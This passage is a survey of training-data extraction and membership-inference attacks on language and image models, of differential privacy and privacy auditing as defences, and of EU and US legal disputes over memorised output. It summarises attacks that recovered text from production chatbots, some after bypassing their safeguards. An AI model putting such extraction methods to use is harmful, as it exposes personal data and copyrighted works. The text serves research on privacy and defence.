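- Attribute inference fills in a missing detail of a record that the attacker partly knows, such as the illness of a named patient.
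- Property inference estimates something about the whole dataset, such as the share of women among a bank's customers, without revealing anything about a particular customer.

The best-known reconstruction attack, from 2015, targeted a face-recognition classifier that returned a confidence score for each name it covered. The attackers chose a name and adjusted an image until the classifier was confident that it showed that person, which produced a blurred but recognisable face. The image resembled the training photographs under that name because they all showed the same person, but it was not a copy of any of them. If a label covers many different things, the same method gives only a rough average of them.

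Attribute inference is easy to overrate, because a correct guess may come from general knowledge. *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) describes earlier attempts to use language models trained on medical records to infer patients' illnesses from their names. These attempts did worse than always guessing the most common illness.

### Generate, rank, verify

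To extract training data from a language model, an attacker usually generates a large amount of text, ranks the passages by how likely they are to come from that data, and verifies the highest-ranked ones. The ranking uses membership scores such as the zlib score and the reference ratio.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) used this method on GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They combined three ways of generating text with six ways of ranking it, and kept 100 candidates from each of the 18 combinations. OpenAI confirmed that more than 600 of these 1,800 passages were word-for-word training data. One contained a person's name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. GPT-2 had memorised a small number of passages even though its average loss was only about 10% lower on its training data than on new text. Many researchers had assumed that a model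 with so little overfitting would not leak its training data.

The team verified its candidates by searching the web by hand, so it could check very few of them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) automated the search in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They counted a passage as extracted if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched the training data. Apart from quotations, news articles written after that data was collected never shared more than 25 tokens with it, and they doubled that figure to be safe. They generated a billion tokens from each of nine open models and found between 365,000 and 2.9 million different memorised sequences per model. Earlier attacks had evidently extracted much more training data than anyone could verify at the time.

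ChatGPT seemed to reveal almost none of its training data until Nasr and colleagues found an attack that stopped it from answering like a chatbot. The attack made it output training data 150 times as often, and the team recovered more than 10,000 examples for $200 in fees. The attack was specific to the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. The team gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing it.

More elaborate membership scores do little to improve the ranking. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) took 1,000 passages that each appeared once in the training data of GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. They gave the model the first half of each passage, generated 20 continuations per passage and ranked them in eleven ways. Ranking by probability put the correct continuation first 50.8% of the time,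 and the best alternative score did so 51.0% of the time. Nearly half of the top candidates were wrong, even though the benchmark's designers had chosen passages that were fairly easy to extract.

Fine-tuning on private data can make extraction much easier. Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on emails, 2,000 of which contained a phone number. When given the text before a number that appeared once in the fine-tuning data, one model completed the number correctly 33.5% of the time and the other did so 44.8% of the time. For numbers that appeared five times, the rates were 73.6% and 94.4%. The emails came from a public collection that both models may have already trained on, so the rates for a single appearance may be too high.

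### Extraction as a probability

The standard test for extraction gives the model 50 tokens of a training text and checks whether it continues with the next 50 exactly. In this test, the model always picks the most probable next token, so it gives the same answer every time. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can miss a memorised passage. In one example, the correct token was the most probable one at the first 36 positions but only the second most probable at the 37th. The model picked the wrong token there, and the rest of its output no longer matched the passage. When it instead picked at random from the more probable tokens, as many commercial systems do, it produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

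Hayes and colleagues therefore define extraction by probability. Let q be the chance that one attempt yields the passage. The chance that n independent attempts yield it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing the training text (q = 1%), an attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of producing it at least once, and 299 for a 95% chance. If q is 16.2%, four attempts are enough for an even chance. Repeated attempts are most useful to an attacker who can recognise the right answer, for example by calling a phone number.

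Because q is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens, it shrinks quickly as a passage gets longer. A 50-token passage has a q of about 0.5% if every token has a probability of 90%, and about 60% if every token has a probability of 99%. Anyone who can see the token probabilities can calculate q without generating any text. For *The Great Gatsby* and Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 70B, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an extraction rate of 7.24% with the standard test and 20.91% with the probabilistic test, which uses q.

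### Books in open-weight models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models to measure how much of 200 books they had memorised. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. The team picked half of the 200 at random and chose the rest, which included popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. It tested 100-token passages starting every ten characters and counted the second half of a passage as extracted if q was at least 0.1%.

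Most of the models had memorised little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* by this measure, and q was at least 50% for 43% of the book. It had also memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*, but less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. The rate was about 0.6% in a random sample from the whole of Books3, so a model can have a low average and still have memorised a particular book almost completely.

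Training on a book does not by itself lead to memorisation. At a q of 1% or more, 91% of the Harry Potter book was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.4% from Pythia 12B, which had also trained on Books3.

The test supplies the first half of every passage, so these percentages do not show that someone could obtain a whole book this way. In a separate experiment, the team gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening words of the Harry Potter book and let it continue from its own output. The model generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages.

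### Books, pictures and DNA from other systems

Commercial chatbots usually hide their token probabilities, and many refuse or filter requests for copyrighted text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of a book, had the model continue in many short steps, and counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

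| Model | Share of the book recovered | Had to bypass safeguards | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | $1.37 |

The table's figures can't reliably rank the models, because the settings differed and each figure comes from a single run. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so it may have memorised more than it output. Most experiments with other copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced almost all of *1984*. As a check, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and the attack failed at the first step. All four models now have successors, which may behave differently.

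Extraction also works on other kinds of data. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) recovered more than a thousand training images from image generators, including photographs of individual people, by generating and filtering pictures. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (October 2026) described the recovery of long training sequences from Evo 2 7B, a DNA model, using only its output. The check on each match included the complexity of the sequence, presumably because DNA contains simple repeats that a model could produce without memorising them.

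### Memorised or merely predictable

Predictable text causes the same problem in ordinary language. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a published method that searches for a short input that makes a model output a chosen sentence. The method worked on a famous remark by the ice-hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it worked just as well on a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after Meta had trained the model. Success with this method is therefore no evidence of memorisation.

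Running the same test on similar texts that the developer cannot have used shows how many apparent extractions could be due to predictable text. The team tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from pages dated 2024, after that data ended. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, so predictability could account for about 24% of the apparent extractions. It reproduced the next 50 tokens for 37 training passages and one later passage, which turned out to contain training text.

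The two groups of passages came from different years, and the WikiMIA benchmark had the same flaw. If the 2024 passages were harder to predict, the true share of false extractions at 10 tokens would be higher than 24%. The difference in dates is much less likely to explain the result of 37 to one at 50 tokens.

The team compared each book with a later book by the same author. After removing quotations from older works, it used the highest q in the later book as the threshold for memorisation. The thresholds were between 10^-27 and 10^-21, far below the 0.1% threshold used in the 2025 study. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But each threshold depends on one comparison book, so its false-positive rate is unknown.

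Much of that memorised text cannot practically be extracted. An attacker would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts for a 95% chance of extracting a passage with a q of 10^-21. At a thousand attempts per second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 attempts per passage, an attacker could recover only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Cooper and colleagues propose calling a passage extractable only if the model has memorised it and a realistic number of attempts would produce it.

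### Why extraction and membership tests disagree

Extraction can succeed where membership tests are weak, because it needs only the few passages that a model has memorised strongly. The 50-token check on Wikipedia would have an AUC of about 0.504 as a membership test, hardly better than guessing, because it misses more than 99% of the passages from the training data. But all 38 passages it flagged contained training text.

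The reverse happens because a membership test relies on a rise in a text's probability, which can be detectable even when the final probability is tiny. If training raises a passage's q from 10^-30 to 10^-25, a test with good reference models may detect the change, but nobody could obtain the passage by sampling. This explains how, in the experiment on language models, LiRA could identify training texts that were impractical to extract.

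A successful extraction also does not show where the developer got the text. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books, but it could complete a few passages in *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that these were well-known quotations, including some from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. An author who wants to show that a developer used a particular book needs passages that are not widely quoted elsewhere.

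### Memorised output in court

In 2025, a German court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by the music rights organisation GEMA over memorised output. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court found that extracted text and the memorised work inside the model can both be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

A Munich court later ruled for GEMA against the music generator Suno over six well-known songs. GEMA had entered each song's lyrics, style and title but nothing about its melody, harmony or rhythm, and the court recognised elements of the original compositions in the results. It considered the songs too long and complex for the similarity to be a coincidence. Entering the lyrics of new songs that Suno could not have trained on would have tested directly whether it was. Suno argued that its users' requests had caused any similarity, but the court held the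 company responsible because the requests were simple and Suno had chosen the training data, as The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights* explains.

The Munich court also applied US law to the training in the United States, and rejected Suno's defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission. The court said the case differed from two California rulings of June 2025, in which Anthropic and Meta had successfully argued that training on books was fair use, because the models in those cases had not given users substantial access to the training data.

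The absence of copied output mattered in California too. The court ruled as it did on Anthropic partly because training had not produced infringing substitutes for the books, according to Mondaq's *Out Of The Shadow Library* (2026). Ahmed and colleagues point out that the plaintiffs in both cases offered no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their works. Coates, one of the plaintiffs suing Meta, might have had such evidence, because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by the matched-book standard, although much less may be extractable in practice.

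Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement, which a judge approved in July 2026, does not release claims about what Anthropic's models output, according to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). In September 2026, a US appeals court ruled that training a legal search tool on another company's case summaries was not fair use. The court said the tool differed from generative AI because it could not generate text, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

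More than a hundred US lawsuits over generative AI are pending. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) think courts applying current law will most likely decide that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They find this unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented Meta and Anthropic in such cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

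The Harry Potter book would probably meet that test for Llama 3.1 70B, since its opening words were enough to produce the rest. *The Da Vinci Code* is a harder case, because a court could consider the 68.5% that the model had memorised or only the 12.3% that 100,000 attempts per passage could recover. The choice could be very costly for a developer, because US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, which the 2025 book study warns could include the model itself.

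## Training methods and output limits that reduce leakage

A developer can reduce leakage by limiting how much the model depends on any one record during training, or by restricting what the trained model returns. Only limits built into training can give a mathematical guarantee, and the standard guarantee is differential privacy.

### The limit on any membership test

Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ only in that one of them contains an extra record. Training involves random choices, so each set could lead to many different models. In the definition that Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) use in *Let's Ask Gauss*, a training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

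Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε limits how much the extra record can change the probability of any outcome, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions to that limit. Smaller values of both give stronger protection.

The limit on membership inference follows in one step. Let D be the set with the extra record, and let S contain every model for which an attacker's test would flag that record. The probability on the left is then the test's true-positive rate (TPR), and the one on the right is its false-positive rate (FPR), so

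TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

This holds for every possible test, including white-box tests and tests that nobody has invented yet. It also limits the positive predictive value (PPV), because a positive result can multiply the odds of membership by at most e^ε if δ is negligible. The table ignores δ:

| ε | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | Highest PPV if 1% of tested records are members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
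| 2 | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 8 | no limit | 97% |

For ε = 8, the formula gives a maximum TPR of 298%, which is no limit because a TPR cannot exceed 100%. Applying the definition to the unflagged outcomes lowers the maximum to 99.97%, which is still too high to be useful. The guarantee starts to matter only at stricter thresholds, such as an FPR of 0.001%, where it limits the TPR to 3%. But LiRA identified only 2.2% of members at that FPR on an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, which is already below the limit. An ε of 8 therefore guarantees little protection for the average record, though it could still protect the most exposed ones.

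### Why models with a large ε can resist attacks

Jebreel and colleagues consider a guarantee meaningful only if ε is at most 1, but models with much larger values often withstand known attacks. *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci, 2023) cites Carlini and colleagues' observation that even models with an ε above 5,000 had some protection against membership inference.

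Differential privacy's guarantee holds even against an attacker far stronger than most real ones. This attacker may choose all the other training records, or even pick a training set that contains only the record being tested. An outsider usually doesn't know the other records, and their effect on the model helps to hide the effect of the tested record. Many outsiders can also see only the model's answers. Under the extreme conditions that the guarantee allows for, researchers have built attacks that reach the theoretical limit, so a better proof could not give a much stronger guarantee for the same training method.

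Leemann and colleagues propose a weaker privacy guarantee, which assumes that the training set is drawn at random. Under this guarantee, ordinary training already provides some privacy, and a developer who wants more can add less noise than the stronger guarantee requires. They recommend it only where attackers cannot insert their own records, for example when a few trusted hospital staff control the data. A model trained on web pages would not qualify, since anyone can publish a page.

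### Private training step by step

The usual method is DP-SGD, a version of the ordinary training procedure with two changes to each update and a running account of the privacy loss:

1. The software picks a random batch of training records.
2. For each record, it calculates the gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust the model's parameters to fit that record better. If the gradient is longer than a limit C, the software shortens it to C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
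3. The software adds the shortened gradients together, adds random noise to every number in the total, and updates the model.
4. An accounting program works out the ε and δ for all the updates combined. It takes into account that each record appears in only some of the batches.

Clipping limits the length of each record's gradient, so even a very unusual record cannot move the model far in one update. The noise then hides a movement of that size. Without clipping, an unusual record could have an arbitrarily long gradient, and no fixed amount of noise would be enough to hide its effect.

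*VaultGemma* (Google's VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. At its release, it was the largest open-weight model trained this way. Its privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10^-10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

Google added noise with a standard deviation of 0.61C to each parameter's total. Across a billion parameters, the noise formed a vector with a length of about 19,000C. A batch of 1,000 sequences can contribute a vector of length 1,000C at most, which is far smaller than the noise. Google used batches of about 518,000 sequences, in which patterns shared by many texts could add up to more than the noise. Over 100,000 updates, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, four times the size of its training collection, on 2,048 of Google's specialised chips.

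### The cost in accuracy

The VaultGemma Team compared the model with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, which dates from 2019. These are three of the benchmark scores:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (completing descriptions) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
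| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

The team concluded that private training produced models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found a smaller gap in the factual accuracy of generated text. VaultGemma averaged 39.5% on science topics, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2. Differential privacy may not explain the whole gap in either comparison, because Google trained VaultGemma with the data and methods of the older Gemma 2.

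In return, the team detected no memorisation. It gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training texts, and the model never continued with the next 50, even approximately. All the ordinary Gemma models reproduced some text. This test could miss passages that a model outputs only occasionally, but the guarantee covers those too. For example, suppose a random nine-digit number appears in just one training sequence. An attacker with 1,000 guesses would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding it without the model, and at most about a 7.4-in-a-million chance with the model.

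The protection is weaker for repeated information. The guarantee treats each copy of a sequence as a separate record, and Google's data could include the same document up to seven times. With seven copies, applying the definition once per copy raises the effective ε from 2 to 14, which gives no meaningful protection. Long documents have a similar problem, because Google split them into several sequences.

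Using differential privacy only for fine-tuning takes less compute than using it throughout training. The VaultGemma Team warns that this can create a false sense of security, since the model may already have memorised private details from its original training data.

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. For the published averages discussed earlier, with d measurements on each of n people, the error had to approach √d/n to hide who took part. Gaucher and colleagues point out that one differentially private method has about this error, so its loss of accuracy is close to the minimum when d is larger than n. Nobody has shown the same for VaultGemma.

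### Checking the guarantee with planted records

A coding error or a wrong setting can make the real ε larger than the one a developer reports. Privacy auditing looks for such errors by planting canaries, the artificial records mentioned earlier, and running membership tests on them. Rearranging the formula for the TPR gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If a test achieves a TPR of 99.9% at an FPR of 0.1%, as LiRA did for the most exposed CIFAR-10 image, ε must be at least 6.9. An audit can therefore disprove a claim that ε is 2, but it can never confirm one, because a better test might find more leakage.

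The traditional audit trains the model many times, with and without a canary. With few runs, even a perfect result is weak evidence. If the test makes no mistakes in 50 runs of each kind, the true FPR could still be about 6% and the true TPR about 94%, which supports only a lower bound of about 2.8 on ε. According to *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026), standard audits need well over 100 runs, which is impractical for a large model.

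In 2023, Steinke and colleagues introduced an audit that needs only one training run. The auditor creates many canaries and adds a random selection of them to the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries the model trained on and may skip the uncertain ones. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) explains that the lower bound on ε depends on how many guesses the auditor makes and how many are right. If each canary had a 50% chance of inclusion and δ is negligible, each guess has at most an e^ε/(1 + e^ε) chance of being right, which is 73% for an ε of 1. An auditor who got 90 out of 100 guesses right could conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 1.6.

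One-run audits take less compute but tend to give looser bounds. Canaries can also interfere with one another, making each harder to detect. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) adjusts the pixels of the canaries to make the audit more sensitive, and Dagréou and colleagues design canaries that are easy to detect but interfere with the others as little as possible.

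Agrawal and colleagues instead changed how auditors use the results. Earlier methods reduced each canary's score to a yes-or-no guess. The new method keeps the scores and fits one bell curve to the canaries in the training data and another to those left out. On a CIFAR-10 model with a theoretical ε of 8, it gave a lower bound of about 6.7, while two earlier methods gave 4.7 and 3.3. Of the three, only the new method would have shown that a claimed ε of 5 was too low for that model.

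This audit is white-box because the auditor sees the noisy gradient at every update. Its calculation also assumes that the rest of the training data does not affect the canaries' scores and each canary has the largest gradient that clipping allows. The result is therefore closer to a worst case than to what a customer could learn by querying the model.

### Rounded scores and label-only attacks

Restricting the output of an ordinary model is easier than training a model to leak less. The information stays in the model, so these restrictions usually make an attack harder without ruling it out.

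Rounding confidence scores is one such restriction. In the earlier LiRA example, an image's converted scores averaged 5 for models trained on it and 2 for models trained without it, with a variance of 1. If the service rounds its confidence to two decimal places, an attacker who flags the image whenever the service returns 1.00 gets a TPR of 38% and an FPR of 0.05%. An attacker with the exact scores could do no better at that FPR. Rounding to one decimal place helps much more. The service then returns 1.0 for 98% of models trained on the image but also for 17% of the others, so a single query cannot give strong evidence of membership.

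The attacker can respond by querying slightly altered copies of the image and combining the answers. This works even if the service returns only a label. The attacker changes the image step by step until the label changes. Training tends to make a model more certain about its training images, so it usually takes a larger change to make the model mislabel them. The attacker uses the size of that change in place of the missing confidence score. Attacks that do this are called label-only attacks.

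Hiding the scores therefore stops attacks that read them directly, but it makes membership inference harder rather than impossible. Label-only attacks can still search for the point where the label changes. This resembles searching for adversarial examples, which can take hundreds of queries, whereas LiRA, which uses the scores, needs between one and 18. Changing the training may be more effective. Jebreel and colleagues cite research in which transfer learning combined with randomisation weakened label-only attacks. The measures against overfitting that they tested also reduce the difference between members and non-members that all these attacks exploit.

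Hiding a chatbot's token probabilities stops attackers from computing the standard membership scores, which estimate whether a text was in the training data, but users can still extract memorised text from its answers. A robot's output is its movement, and OpenVLA's movements revealed more about its training data than its probabilities did.

### Duplicates, filters, query limits and unlearning

Removing duplicates from the training data makes a model less likely to memorise the repeated text. It also makes membership harder to infer, as the OLMo 2 experiment with repeated papers showed. The remaining copy can still leak, since some phone numbers that appeared only once in the email experiment leaked. Removing duplicates doesn't protect a record that was always unique, such as an unusual medical scan. Quotations and reworded copies are harder to find, so a famous passage may still appear in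 the data many times.

An output filter can compare a model's answer with the training data and block long matches. This stops exact copies, but translations or slightly altered versions may get through. The filter can also create a new membership test, because a user who asks the model to repeat a text and sees the answer blocked learns that the text is probably in the protected collection. Training a model to refuse such requests is no more reliable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still produced a nearly complete copy of a Harry Potter book.

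A query limit works best against attacks that need many attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a memorised passage, a limit of 100 attempts still gives the attacker a 63% chance of success. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, the same limit leaves the attacker a 0.01% chance. An attacker can get around the limit by using several accounts, and the limit barely affects a membership test that needs only one query. None of these restrictions on output protects an open-weight model, because anyone can run a copy without them.

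Unlearning is an attempt to remove a record's influence from a model after training, for example when someone asks a company to delete their data. Retraining from the beginning without the record removes its influence completely from the new model, provided no other copy or quotation of it remains in the data. Because retraining is expensive, developers may instead adjust the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on the record. They often check the result with membership tests, but a test that finds nothing may be too weak. Neither method affects copies of the old model that other people have already downloaded. Someone with both versions could also compare them, and a large change in the model's confidence on one record would suggest that the developer had removed it.

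### The European standard for an anonymous model

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information, so developers have a reason to claim that their models are anonymous. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out when national regulators should accept this claim. The likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries must both be "insignificant" for any person whose data was used in training. Regulators must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

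Because the standard covers "any" person, a low average risk is not enough if a few records are badly exposed. The opinion names membership inference as one attack developers should test for, but warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covers. It recommends techniques such as differential privacy but sets no maximum ε. It notes that restricting output can reduce the risk from queries but may do nothing to stop someone with direct access to the model. Regulators can therefore expect more of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can use.

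In September 2025, the EU's highest court ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data can be personal for one organisation but not for an independent recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone (Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook*, 2026). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) applied this principle in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (EDPB, 2026), which it adopted on July 7. The public consultation ran until October 30 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026).

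The draft includes a test much like the comparison in differential privacy. An organisation can produce one version of its data or model with a person's record and one without. If someone can infer a fact about the person only from the version with the record, the inference depends on that person's data. If they can infer it equally well from both versions, the inference reflects the general population.

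Under the draft, an attack can succeed even if it works against only one person, but the attacker must be confident enough in the result to treat that person differently. In the EDPB's example, an attacker infers salaries from a large dataset and gets one employee's right, but cannot tell which one is right, so the attack does not count. By this reasoning, a membership test with a very low PPV might not count either. Limits on access help, but the draft does not treat them as sufficient by themselves. It also predicts that AI agents will make attacks cheaper.

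EU lawmakers may change the rules further. On October 21, 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports that the Council would keep the definition of personal data and add an article on data with names replaced by codes. The campaign group noyb believes the changes would in practice narrow the definition, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The group also says another new article would presume that companies have a legitimate interest in using personal data for AI, so they would not need consent.

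None of this is law yet. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, which had not adopted a position when The Paypers published its report. If noyb is right about the new article, developers would have less need to prove that a model is anonymous, because they could more easily justify training and using a model that is not anonymous.
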